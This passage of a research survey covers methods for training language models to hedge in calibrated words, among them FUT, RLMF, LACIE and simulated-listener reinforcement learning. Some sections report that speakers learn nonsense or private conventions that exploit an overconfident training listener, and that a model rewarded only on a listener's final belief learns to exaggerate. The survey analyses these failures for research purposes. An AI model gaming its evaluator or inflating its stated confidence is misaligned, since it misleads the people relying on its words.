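FUT represents the listener in two ways, through a lexicon and a judge. The lexicon comes from a meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues that averages earlier studies of 35 expressions. The judge, GPT-5, scores the decisiveness of each answer. To check it, the researchers labelled 100 answers themselves, following the same meta-analysis, and their labels had a rank correlation of 0.92 with GPT-5's scores. This shows that GPT-5 applies the lexicon reliably, but it provides no new evidence about how people read the answers.

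A test with a different lexicon makes the dependence clearer. Eikema and colleagues replaced all nine hedges, for example "quite likely" with "good chance", and made the same changes in the examples they gave the judge. The 13B model scored 0.80. This shows that a model can learn more than one lexicon, but it might also have scored well with a much stranger lexicon if the judge's examples had matched.

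Another version, trained to predict its confidence as a number, scored 0.81 on PopQA. Learning the words was therefore about as easy as learning the numbers they express, and a system could learn the numbers first and choose the words later.

### Beyond short trivia answers

At least 98% of the answers in FUT's training data contain a single assertion, and Eikema and colleagues tested FUT only on trivia. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, applied it to four other models and ten datasets, including school science, competition maths and reading comprehension. They scored the answers with cMFG\*, a variant of cMFG that sorts answers by confidence into groups of equal size and weights each group by the range of confidence it covers. The equal sizes avoid empty groups when a model is never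 very unsure.

FUT raised the models' average scores from 0.52–0.60 to 0.64–0.67, about as much as the MetaFaith prompt did. Liu and colleagues write that its benefits are largely confined to questions like those it was trained on, but their results for Qwen3-8B show the opposite. That model scored 0.57 on PopQA and 0.48 on SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions, and at least 0.66 on each of the other eight datasets. The clearest failure outside trivia was Qwen3-1.7B on competition maths, where FUT lowered the score from 0.50 to 0.28. FUT is meant to leave the models' answers unchanged, but it reduced average accuracy from 0.55 to 0.38 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.49 to 0.32 in Qwen3-1.7B. The other two models lost no accuracy.

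### Rewarding honest confidence scores

In their own method, Liu and colleagues first train the model to write a confidence score from 0.00 to 1.00 after each sentence. A second model later turns the scores into hedges.

Training starts with 1,800 examples that teach the format. The main stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes 32 answers to each question and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Let c be the score the model gives a sentence, g its intrinsic confidence in that sentence, and a the correctness of the whole answer (1 if correct, 0 if not). The reward is a weighted sum of five parts.

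| Part of the reward | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | average of 1 − (c − g)² over the sentences | 12 |
| Factual calibration | 1 − (average c − a)² | 1 |
| Correctness | a | 1 |
| Exact format | 1 if perfect, −1 otherwise | 3 |
| Partial format errors | from 0 down to −1 | 3 |

The weights determine what the model learns to report when its confidence and accuracy differ. For a one-sentence answer that is right with probability p, only the first two parts depend on c. Setting the slope of their expected value to zero gives

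$$24(c-g) + 2(c-p) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{12g+p}{13}$$

Model A in the earlier table had an intrinsic confidence of 0.95 but was right only 60% of the time. This reward would teach it to report 0.92. The factual part therefore barely corrects an overconfident model, although the correctness part may improve its answers.

In early experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, every part of the reward helped. Without the correctness reward, accuracy on PopQA fell from 0.39 to 0.27. Without either format reward, few answers had a valid confidence score. Lowering the faithfulness weight from 12 to 5 reduced the faithfulness score from 0.65 to 0.50, and raising the weight to 25 reduced the score to 0.57.

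### Scaling the reward by self-judgment

Ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind compares each answer's reward with the average for its group of 32. The difference is called the advantage, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Liu and colleagues' method, RLMF, adds what they call metacognitive feedback, which gives extra weight to answers whose quality the model judges accurately.

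After each answer, they ask the model how confident it is, from 0 to 1, that its stated scores match its internal confidence. This is F_pred. The actual result, F_gold, is the share of sentences in which c is within 0.10 of g. The accuracy of the self-judgment is

$$Z = 1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

and the advantage becomes

$$A = (o-\bar o) + \begin{cases}(f-\bar f)(1+Z) & \text{if } f>\bar f\\[1mm] f-\bar f & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

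Here f is the weighted faithfulness reward, o is the sum of the other weighted rewards, and a bar marks the group's average. Suppose two one-sentence answers both have accurate scores, so F_gold is 1, and f is 0.20 above average for each. If the model predicts 0.9 for the first, Z is 0.99 and the 0.20 becomes 0.40. If it predicts 0.3 for the second, Z is 0.51 and the 0.20 becomes 0.30, so training reinforces the first answer more strongly. Below-average answers are not scaled, so a model can't gain by writing bad scores and correctly predicting that they are bad.

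The idea is that a model that can tell how well it is doing will also learn how to do better. But the formula also multiplies the faithfulness advantage of every good answer by a factor between 1 and 2, whatever the model predicts. Liu and colleagues tested several forms of Z but not a constant multiplier, so part of the benefit may come from reinforcing good answers more strongly in general. They also report that Z rose during training. That could happen without any gain in self-knowledge, because if a model always predicts a high F, its predictions become more accurate as its scores improve.

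The model's self-judgments also determine which questions are used for training. Before training, the model hedges its answers to PopQA questions in words and rates, from 0 to 100, how well the wording matches its confidence. The 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest form the training set.

### Results and ablations

The table shows average cMFG\* over the ten datasets. "Ordinary RL" uses the same rewards and selected questions, without the scaling by Z.

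| Model | Untrained | FUT | Ordinary RL | RLMF, numbers | RLMF, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

For Llama, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.84 when the model expressed confidence in numbers and to 0.82 when it used words. The untrained score appears to be for hedges in words, since untrained models were prompted to use them, so 0.82 is the fairer figure to compare with 0.60. Accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.41.

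Some of this gain could come from hedging more, as with any rise from about 0.5 towards 0.75, but a breakdown by confidence suggests that hedging doesn't explain all of it. After ordinary RL, Llama scored 0.71 on PopQA answers with a confidence below 0.1 and 0.90 on those above 0.9. A model that always reported 0.5 would score about 0.55 in both groups.

Liu and colleagues say that RLMF improves on standard RL by up to 63%. That figure comes from Qwen3-8B, which standard RL made slightly worse. For the other three models, the improvement is about 9%. Choosing the questions by self-rating matters about as much for Llama. With random questions, RLMF's scores on the ten datasets average 0.78.

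The results are sensitive to details. Llama's average falls from 0.84 to 0.74 if a score must be within 0.05 of the intrinsic confidence to count as accurate, and to 0.77 if Z uses the absolute difference instead of the square. Replacing 1 + Z with 2 + Z gives 0.76, and using Z alone gives 0.69. Liu and colleagues chose the training checkpoint that scored best on PopQA test questions, so the published numbers are probably somewhat too high.

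The paper presents the method as generalising from PopQA alone, which is true only of the reinforcement learning. The 1,800 format examples came from all ten datasets and included estimated confidences. Without training on these examples, Llama still scored between 0.77 and 0.84 on the nine datasets with reported figures, while Qwen3-8B's average dropped from 0.83 to 0.69. The evidence that Llama generalises is therefore fairly convincing, but Qwen3-8B's generalisation depends on having seen examples from each task.

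The trained models also hedged better than much larger ones. With a prompt that asked for careful hedging and with little or no reasoning, GPT-5 scored 0.61, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. So training can teach a small model to hedge well, and large models don't acquire this skill automatically. But the trained Llama was right only 41% of the time, compared with 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its hedging doesn't make it a better source for someone who needs a correct date.

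### Turning scores into hedges

A separate step converts the scores into words. Liu and colleagues sort hedges into bins 0.05 wide by the average confidence people assigned them. For each sentence, they draw 20 hedges at random from the bin that contains the sentence's score. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, picks from these hedges and rewrites the answer to suit a given style and audience. Using Qwen3-8B or GPT-5 mini instead changed the average scores by at most 0.03.

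This split is practical because switching to a new lexicon or audience requires no new training. It also means the trained model never learns to choose words. Its rewards compare one number with another, and the listener is represented only by the hedge bins and the judge that scores the finished text. The judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rates how assertive a sentence sounds. In the methods that use a simulated listener, the reward instead depends on what a reader would conclude from the text.

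The bins are also finer than the distinctions most people make with these words. People interpret "likely" so differently that a listener probably won't notice the difference between a hedge for 0.72 and one for 0.77. And with 20 phrases for the same score, a regular user has less chance to learn what any one of them means.

### The people behind the hedges

The ratings in these bins come from two sources. One is an online survey by Flanagan and Fagen-Ulmschneider, in which just over 120 participants rated 18 phrases. Chaudhry and colleagues also took their lexicon from this survey. The other is a dataset from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025), which covers whole sentences instead of a short list of phrases.

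Tao and colleagues had four language models write answers at five levels of confidence, from high to a refusal to answer. They sampled 10,000 of these sentences and paid crowd workers to rate each one five times, from 0 (very uncertain) to 100 (very confident). The paper doesn't give the number of workers, but there were at least 100, because each survey had 100 sentences and nobody could complete more than five.

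Tao and colleagues filtered out about three quarters of the 50,000 ratings, leaving 12,762. They identified workers who had followed the instruction to give refusals a zero, calculated the mean and standard deviation of those workers' ratings at each level, and discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from the mean for its level. About two thirds of the ratings would have remained if all the workers had answered like this reference group and their answers had roughly followed a bell curve. Tao and colleagues also required three valid ratings per sentence, which left 1,622 sentences, 988 of them at the "moderate" level.

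This filter removes careless answers, but it also removes people who read a hedge differently from the majority, so listeners disagree more than the resulting averages suggest. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that averaging is a compromise, since 30% and 70% could both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". They suggest that a distribution for each hedge might be more accurate.

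The workers also rated how confident a sentence sounds, ignoring whether it was correct. This is slightly different from the probability a listener would decode, which also depends on what the listener already expects. The instructions may have shaped the ratings too, because they included example ratings, such as 60 for a sentence with "I believe" and 30 for one with "might have been".

Tao and colleagues used these ratings to train a mapper, a small language model that assigns a confidence score to a sentence. On the 1,622 sentences, its typical error (root mean square) was about 7 points, compared with 14 for GPT-5 with a simple prompt and 17 for GPT-5 with the decisiveness prompt that faithfulness studies use. The comparison favours the mapper because it was trained on ratings that had passed the same filter as the test ratings. Under the decisiveness prompt, GPT-5 also has to give refusals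 the highest score, whereas the workers had to give them the lowest. The mapper's clearest advantage is speed. It scores a whole test set in about a second, while GPT-5 takes around ten minutes, so the mapper could supply scores during training.

Tao and colleagues used the mapper to test a version of the recipe on Qwen3-8B. They estimated the model's uncertainty from ten samples per question and paired each question with sentences by other models that expressed a matching level of uncertainty. These sentences contained the correct answer, whereas FUT's examples keep the model's own answer. With an ordinary prompt, the AUC (the chance that a right answer sounds more confident than a wrong one) rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on one set of trivia questions. On SimpleQA it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, below the 0.66 that the model reached before this training when asked to hedge.

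No study of these fine-tuned models measured the probabilities that people infer from the models' answers. The largest human test is Liu and colleagues' comparison of RLMF with FUT, in which three graduate students who work with language models judged 120 pairs of answer sets. They preferred RLMF's rewritten answers for diversity, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context in 95% to 98% of comparisons, counting ties as half. FUT has only nine hedges, so it had little chance of winning on diversity. People can still infer the wrong probability from an answer that reads naturally.

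## Training with a simulated listener

Fine-tuning with a lexicon teaches a model which hedge to use for each level of confidence, but it doesn't check what a listener concludes from the answer. Other methods add a simulated listener to the training loop. The model writes a text, a second program reads it and judges how much to trust the answer it gives, and the training signal depends on how that judgment compares with whether the answer is correct. The model can use any wording that leads the listener to an accurate judgment.

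### Calibration for a particular listener

Band and colleagues consider a listener who reads a text and later answers a related question. The language model receives a query q, such as a request for a paragraph about a museum, and writes a text z. The listener then has to answer a question x, such as when the museum opened. The correct answer is y. A forecast function f maps the question and the text to the probability the listener gives each possible answer. For example, f(x, z) might give 0.75 to 1908, 0.15 to 1912 and 0.10 to 1921.

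By their definition, a model is linguistically calibrated for a listener if that listener's forecasts are calibrated. The strictest version, distribution calibration, covers the whole forecast, while confidence calibration covers only the answer with the highest probability:

$$\text{distribution:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_y \mid f(x,z)=p\big]=p$$

$$\text{confidence:}\quad \Pr\big(\text{top answer is correct} \mid \text{its probability is }\beta\big)=\beta$$

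Here **1**<sub>y</sub> is a list with a 1 for the correct answer and a 0 for every other answer. ECE measures confidence calibration. Both versions of calibration depend on the listener as well as the model, so the same paragraphs can be calibrated for a designer who decodes "quite likely" as 0.75 but miscalibrated for one who decodes it as 0.90.

Forecasts also make long texts easier to score. A paragraph with ten claims has no single confidence level to compare with its accuracy, but a forecast can be scored on the claim that matters to the question.

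The reward is the log score of the listener's forecast, log f(x, z)<sub>y</sub>. With the forecast above, the model receives log 0.75 = −0.29 if the museum opened in 1908 and log 0.15 = −1.90 if it opened in 1912. An answer that the paragraph doesn't mention has a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so Band and colleagues replace very small probabilities with 0.0001. The reward is therefore −9.21 when the paragraph omits the correct answer, so training strongly favors mentioning plausible alternatives as well as the best guess.

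### Learning to hedge from summaries

The model needs some ability to hedge before reinforcement learning begins. Band and colleagues give it this ability through a step they call summary distillation. They took 10,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and had Anthropic's Claude 2 turn each into a request for a paragraph on the topic. Llama 2 7B, the model they were training, wrote eight paragraphs for each request. Claude 2 then combined the eight into one, adding statements of confidence based on how often each claim appeared. If six paragraphs dated a museum to 1908 and two to 1912, the summary might give 1908 a 75% chance.

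Fine-tuning on these summaries teaches the model to write similar text in one pass, without first generating and summarizing eight samples. This resembles Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, but the summaries are whole paragraphs and express confidence in both words and numbers.

### The two parts of the simulated listener

Claude could also serve as the listener during reinforcement learning, but calling it for every text would be expensive. Band and colleagues therefore had Claude read paragraphs on 20,000 other questions and trained two smaller models to imitate its forecasts. One extracts every answer a paragraph offers to the question, and the other gives each answer a probability.

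Because the second model scores each answer separately, its probabilities don't have to add up to one. A paragraph that somehow got a probability of 1 for both 1908 and 1912 would earn the full reward whichever date was right. A penalty on the total prevents this:

$$R = \log \tilde f(x,z)_y - \lambda\,\Big|\,1-\sum_{y'}\tilde f(x,z)_{y'}\Big|$$

Here f̃ is the simulated listener's forecast and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the answer 1908 has a 75% chance of being right and 1912 has a 25% chance. Forecasting these probabilities gives an average reward of −0.56. Raising both to 1 removes this loss, but they then sum to 2, so the penalty is λ. If λ were 0.5, the inflated forecast would get −0.5, slightly more than the accurate one. Band and colleagues prove that any λ above 1 makes the reward strictly proper, and they use 5.

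A second penalty discourages strange texts that happen to get good forecasts from the simulated listener. It is 0.1 × log(π<sub>RL</sub>(z | q) / π<sub>SFT</sub>(z | q)), which compares the text's probability under the model in training with its probability under the model from the summary step. A text that has become 100 times as probable is penalized by 0.46. The average of this log ratio over texts is the KL divergence, a common measure of how far one distribution has moved from another.

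### Results with simulated and human listeners

The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of listeners' forecasts, where lower is better. The first column of results is for a Llama 2 7B model trained with reinforcement learning for factual accuracy alone.

| Test and listener | Accuracy training | Summaries only | Summaries and simulated listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Claude | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.108 |
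| TriviaQA, people | 0.404 | 0.163 | 0.116 |
| Jeopardy questions, Claude | 0.359 | 0.162 | 0.088 |
| Science exams (SciQ), Claude | 0.439 | 0.313 | 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions, Claude | 0.620 | 0.389 | 0.342 |
| Biographies, Claude | 0.601 | 0.301 | 0.266 |

Better calibration didn't reduce accuracy. With Claude as the listener, the top answer on TriviaQA was right 63% of the time after accuracy training and 65% after training with the simulated listener.

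The first column makes the method look better than it is. The accuracy-trained model doesn't hedge, so for Claude's forecasts Band and colleagues set its confidence to 1, which makes its ECE equal to its error rate. Almost any hedging would improve on that. The last two columns show that the simulated listener reduces ECE by about a third on TriviaQA and SciQ but only about an eighth on biomedical questions and biographies. The final model's forecasts also cover a wide range of probabilities, so it didn't get its low ECE by always conveying its average accuracy.

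For the biographies, Claude split each text into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. It interpreted hedges using a lexicon of ten phrases from a 1990 study of human judgments, in which "likely" means a probability of 0.75 and "possible" means 0.30. Accuracy rose from 40% to 47%, but Band and colleagues attribute the improvement over accuracy training partly to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

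The human test is the best evidence that the method works for real listeners, whose ECE was nearly the same as Claude's. But these listeners were a selected group. Of 117 crowd workers who took a one-question test, 32 passed, and the 15 who did best on a longer test took part. Band and colleagues later dropped five of these workers and all their answers because the five no longer agreed well with Claude. They told the workers to read the paragraphs literally and gave them examples that used numbers. The workers also saw the correct answer, since they had to judge whether the paragraph's top answer matched it.

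The ten remaining workers judged texts on 1,008 questions. For the final model, their probabilities correlated only 0.63 with Claude's. Two listeners can disagree about many individual paragraphs and still have similar ECEs, because ECE compares averages over groups of answers.

### What the optimality guarantee assumes

Band and colleagues also prove that calibrated forecasts support good decisions. Their theorem applies to the museum designer, who prints when the top answer's decoded probability is above 0.80. If the designer's forecasts are confidence-calibrated, this rule does at least as well on average as any other threshold, and the designer can work out its average cost in advance.

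The proof needs several conditions:

- The forecasts must be calibrated for this listener and for the questions that the listener really faces. The training used trivia questions and a program that imitates Claude.
- The listener must choose the action with the lowest expected cost under the forecast.
- With confidence calibration, the decision must be a choice between acting on an answer and holding back. A decision that also depends on the second most likely answer may need distribution calibration, which Band and colleagues call very hard to achieve in practice.
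- Once the question is known, the query and the text must carry no further information about which answer is correct. This holds for questions with one fixed answer.

Even when these conditions hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the text is useful. A model that always conveyed its average accuracy of, say, 65% would satisfy the theorem, and the designer would do best to phone every time.

The log score rewards informative text. It is highest when the listener's forecast equals the true distribution of answers to the question. A trivia question has only one right answer, so only a model with complete knowledge could reach the maximum. A model with limited knowledge still scores highest when its text leads the listener to a probability that matches how often such answers are right.

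### Learning from accepted and rejected answers

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) use simpler feedback, whether the listener accepts the answer. They prompted Mistral-7B to write ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions and to show how confident it was. A listener, also Mistral-7B, read each response and answered "yes" or "no" to whether it accepted the answer. They instructed the listener to pretend that it knew nothing about the world and to judge only the phrasing. They counted a response as accepted if the listener's probability of "yes" was above 0.66, the median in the training data.

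The listener didn't follow this instruction well. When the speaker and listener were the same model, the listener accepted most answers, however they were phrased. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore replaced the answer with a placeholder, so that the listener saw only that someone was "100% sure" of something or had "no idea".

Comparing the listener's decision with the correct answer gives four outcomes, which they rank in three levels:

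1. The answer is right and the listener accepts it, or it is wrong and the listener rejects it. These two are equally good.
2. The answer is right but the listener rejects it.
3. The answer is wrong but the listener accepts it.

They turned this ranking into 13,785 pairs of responses to the same question, each with a better and a worse response. The speaker then learned from the pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a better response a⁺ and a worse one a⁻, DPO minimises

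$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^+)}{\pi_0(a^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(a^-)}{\pi_0(a^-)}\right]\right)$$

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better response gains probability relative to the worse one. The loss doesn't use the listener directly. But the listener also judges sample responses during training, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues use those judgments to choose which version of the speaker to keep.

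The next table shows the AUC of the listener's probabilities (0.5 is no better than guessing) and how often the speaker gave no answer.

| Speaker | AUC before | AUC after | No answer before | No answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.74 | 1% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.72 | 13% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 13% | 33% |

The average gain is 20.7 points. Training the same models only to prefer right answers over wrong ones raised the AUC by about 7 points, so most of the gain comes from the listener's feedback. But the listener in this test is the same Mistral model that helped create the training data, so the table doesn't show whether other listeners would benefit.

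The training data contained no refusals, yet the trained models often said that they didn't know, mostly on questions they were likely to get wrong. Before training, Mistral-7B was right on 33% of the questions that it later declined and on 62% of the others. For someone who needs an answer, a heavily hedged guess with a 33% chance of being right may still be more useful than no answer.

The trained model also changed its tone in ways that no list of hedging words would capture. Its confident answers contained more detail, and some were brusque. When asked what month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it answered "December", gave its confidence as 100% and added "Duh".

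### Whether people accept fewer wrong answers

To test human listeners, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues chose 100 questions, half of which the original Mistral-7B had answered correctly. Five crowd workers accepted or rejected each answer from the original model and the trained one. The answers were presented as coming from a teammate in a trivia game. The analysis leaves out questions whose answers the workers already knew.

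| Human decisions | Original model | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers but almost as many right ones. This result matters more than the AUC table because none of these people took part in the training. Still, the test was small and covered only one model. Some of the improvement may also come from "I don't know" responses, which listeners can easily reject without interpreting a graded hedge.

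### Why accept-or-reject feedback doesn't teach graded words

LACIE teaches a model when to sound sure, but gives it little reason to distinguish "likely" from "almost certain". Suppose the three levels of the ranking are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, and the model's answer has a probability p of being right. If the model sounds sure, the listener accepts, and the model gets 2 points when it is right and none when it is wrong. If it sounds unsure, the listener rejects, and it gets 1 point when it is right and 2 when it is wrong. The expected scores are

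$$\text{sure: } 2p \qquad\qquad \text{unsure: } p+2(1-p)=2-p$$

Sounding sure is better when 2p > 2 − p, which means when p is above 2/3.

| Chance of being right | Score if it sounds sure | Score if it sounds unsure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | unsure |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.40 | unsure |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 1.30 | sure |
| 0.95 | 1.90 | 1.05 | sure |

Answers with a 70% and a 95% chance of being right will therefore probably sound alike. The museum designer, who needs to make a phone call at 70% and print at 95%, couldn't tell them apart.

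Other scores move the threshold but don't add grades. If the levels are worth a, b and c points, from best to worst, the threshold is

$$\frac{a-c}{(a-b)+(a-c)}$$

which lies between 1/2 and 1 for any scores that respect the ranking. The scoring rules shown to the human listeners, for example, gave 1 point for a right decision, −0.5 for rejecting a right answer and −1 for accepting a wrong one. That puts the threshold at 4/7, or about 57%, although the instructions told people to reject an answer if it was less than 50% likely to be right.

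DPO uses only the order of each pair, so LACIE has no point values, and its real threshold depends on which pairs are in the data. The 0.66 in LACIE is a separate cut-off for the listener's probability of saying "yes". The trained model may still use some graded language, because it started with some, but the feedback treats all accepted answers as equally accepted. Scoring the listener's probability directly avoids this, because the expected log score is highest when the decoded probability matches the answer's chance of being right, such as 0.70 for a 70% chance and 0.95 for a 95% chance.

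### Private conventions between speaker and listener

A model that trains with one listener may learn wording that only that listener understands. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this problem in a game where a speaker describes one of three images of coloured shapes and a listener has to pick the right one. The speaker's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the listener assigns to the right image, much as in Band and colleagues' method. The listener stays fixed while the speaker trains.

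The speaker could communicate with new listeners when it used a vocabulary of 15 tokens about shapes and colours, but not when it used the 51,000 tokens of the language model GPT-2.

| Vocabulary | New images, training listener | New images, new listeners | Tokens about shapes and colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 51,000 tokens | 94% | 36% | 1% |

Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, so the second speaker's messages gave a new listener almost no information. The listener used in training could still identify images it hadn't seen from those messages. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training listener's overconfidence. It had been trained only on ordinary descriptions but also interpreted nonsense with near certainty, so the speaker could search for nonsense that happened to make it pick the right image.

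Their remedy is to average the probabilities of many listeners, each trained on different data from a different random start. If a single listener gives the right image a probability of 0.98 after a nonsense message, the speaker's loss is only 0.02. When 30 listeners each pick an image confidently but more or less at random, the right image's average probability is about 1/3 and the loss rises to 1.10. With 30 listeners, the gap between training and new listeners closed, and 48% of the speaker's tokens were about shapes and colours. Making 30 variants of one listener by randomly switching off parts of its network (dropout) didn't help, because the variants were overconfident about the same nonsense.

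Language models that write whole paragraphs are less likely to drift into nonsense, especially with a KL penalty like the one Band and colleagues used. They could still develop a private convention about hedges, which would be harder to notice because the English would stay fluent. If a simulated listener reads "fairly sure" as a probability of 0.50, for example, the speaker will use it for guesses. An ensemble of listeners corrects such a misreading only if its members don't share it. Petridis and colleagues found that models from several companies tend to assign higher probabilities to hedges than people do, so averaging their readings would keep that bias.

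A listener fitted to human data would be safer. One candidate is the mapper that Tao and colleagues trained on people's ratings, which is fast enough to use during training. But it scores how confident a sentence sounds and can't identify which answer that confidence applies to, so it could replace only part of Band and colleagues' listener.

### Escape into numbers

A model that is free to choose its wording can satisfy a simulated listener by writing percentages. Band and colleagues acknowledge that their model often states its confidence as a number. For example, its biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne uses "75% confidence", "50% likelihood" and "90% confidence" for three different claims, along with a few phrases such as "I am uncertain".

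The reward favours phrases that the listener reads consistently, because inconsistent readings lower the average log score. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right. If the listener reads "75%" as 0.75, the average score is −0.562. If it reads "quite likely" as 0.65 in half of all paragraphs and 0.85 in the other half, the average is −0.591, even though the mean reading is still 0.75. The difference is small, but it always favours the phrase with the more consistent reading.

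In the human test, when two people read the same paragraph, the correlation between their probabilities was 0.72 after the summary step and 0.89 after training with the simulated listener, although only about 50 questions had more than one reader. The texts had become easier to interpret, and more numbers in them would explain that.

For a listener who is comfortable with percentages, this may be a good outcome. But it means the low ECE mainly shows that people can read numbers, and Band and colleagues report no results for a model that had to use words. The model's numbers are also fairly coarse. In two of the sample texts, one on chemistry and one on cell biology, it uses the same split of 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers.

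### Listeners who ignore what they know

Listeners in both studies were instructed to set aside their own knowledge, which made them depend on the wording, but real listeners usually know something and should use it. Suppose the model gives 1908 a 75% chance, and the designer has separate evidence, such as an old photograph, that is twice as likely if 1908 is right as if it is wrong. The odds rise from 3:1 to 6:1, so the probability becomes 0.86 and the designer can print. If the designer's evidence is instead a web page that the model also learned from, the designer should not count it again, and the probability stays at about 0.75. Neither training method prepares a model for the difference between separate and shared evidence.

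The problem is harder with words because the designer's expectations also affect what "quite likely" seems to mean, as in the earlier calculation where the same phrase came out as 0.75 or 0.83. The model can't learn to allow for this effect from a simulated listener that has no expectations.

A language model's own knowledge can also affect its estimate of what a speaker believes. Belem and colleagues found that models gave lower estimates when this knowledge contradicted the speaker's claim. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues removed the answer to prevent such effects, but this also hides whether the answer is plausible, which a human listener would notice. Band and colleagues leave the answer in. The part of their listener that assigns probabilities started as a copy of the speaker, so it may have the same knowledge and assign too high a probability when the speaker hedges a true answer. The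 similar ECEs for Claude and for people suggest that any such effect was small on TriviaQA.

### Newer work on training against listeners

Much of the recent research on rewarding calibration leaves out the listener. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies a proper scoring rule to the confidence that a reasoning model states about its own answer. This improves calibration, but calibration error on unfamiliar kinds of questions is often still high, as it was for Band and colleagues' model on biomedical questions. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of the Brier score that is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence token closest to its true chance of being right. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several scoring rules as rewards on 965 test questions. Training with the log score gave the lowest ECE, and training with the Brier score best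 separated events that happened from events that didn't. Band and colleagues' choice of the log score therefore still looks reasonable, but these methods teach a model to report numbers, and none tests how a listener decodes a word.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, simulate listeners who update their beliefs in different ways. One type moves only part of the way from a prior belief μ₀ to the belief ν that Bayes' rule would give:

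$$\mu = \chi\mu_0 + (1-\chi)\nu$$

Their speaker plays a prosecutor who presents evidence from historical London trials to a simulated court. Speakers trained against a mixture of listener types changed beliefs 2.5–12% more than speakers trained only against Bayesian ones, even when the listener was GPT-5 mini, which wasn't used in training. This supports Wang and colleagues' case for varied listeners. But the speaker's goal is a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, so the result is about persuasion, not calibration.

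The same equation shows a risk in rewarding only the listener's final estimate. If a listener has μ₀ = 0.5 and χ = 0.3, and the model's answer has a 75% chance of being right, the text must convey 0.86 to leave the listener at 0.75, since 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.86 ≈ 0.75. A model trained only with this listener would learn to exaggerate, like model D in the earlier table, and would mislead anyone who took its words at face value.

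The closest successor to Band and colleagues' method fits the simulated listener to people's decisions instead of a language model's. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, study people who judge whether a short text was written by a person or by AI. Each text comes with a language model's explanation, which points out features to look for but gives no verdict. The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who were right only 51.3% of the time with the original explanations.

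They used these decisions to train a simulated listener that predicts the share of people who will answer "AI". It averages five small networks that all take their input from the language model Qwen 3.6. On new texts, it predicted 71.0% of individual decisions correctly. Shu and colleagues estimate that a program that knows nothing about the individual could reach at most 72.9%, though that estimate relies on only about four decisions for each explanation. They then trained Qwen 3.6 to write explanations, with a reward of 1 + log s, where s is the predicted share of people who choose correctly. A KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point, as in Band and colleagues' method.

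In a randomised experiment, people making new decisions reached 63.7% accuracy with the trained model's explanations, 8 to 12% better than with explanations from models trained in other ways. The other methods included training the model to classify the texts correctly itself and training it on an AI judge's preferences.

Yes-or-no decisions can also convey degrees of confidence if the log score is applied to many people's decisions together, as in this reward. Suppose the model can tell only that a text has a 70% chance of being AI-written. The average reward is then highest when 70% of people answer "AI". If everyone answered "AI", 70% of decisions would be correct on average, compared with 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% when only 70% of people do. Maximizing the reward therefore lowers accuracy somewhat but makes the split of opinion reflect the evidence.

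Shu and colleagues' result makes it more plausible that a program can learn to stand in for human listeners, and that about 20,000 decisions are enough for one narrow task. But their explanations don't express a model's confidence in an answer, so the experiment can't show whether the same approach would teach a model to use "likely" as people understand it. Testing that would require a similar dataset of the probabilities people decode from hedged answers.

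## Choosing words when each word covers a spread of meanings

Most lexicons used so far pair each marker with one probability or one range. Duan and colleagues also give each marker a single number, which they fit to a model's record of right and wrong answers. A single number can describe the average listener but not how much listeners disagree. Suppose every listener decodes one phrase as 0.75, while half decode another as 0.60 and half as 0.90, so that both phrases average 0.75. If a museum date has a 75% chance of being right, phoning costs the designer 20 euros and printing unchecked costs 25 on average. Every designer who reads the first phrase phones, but the half who decode the second as 0.90 print, which raises the average cost to 22.50 euros.

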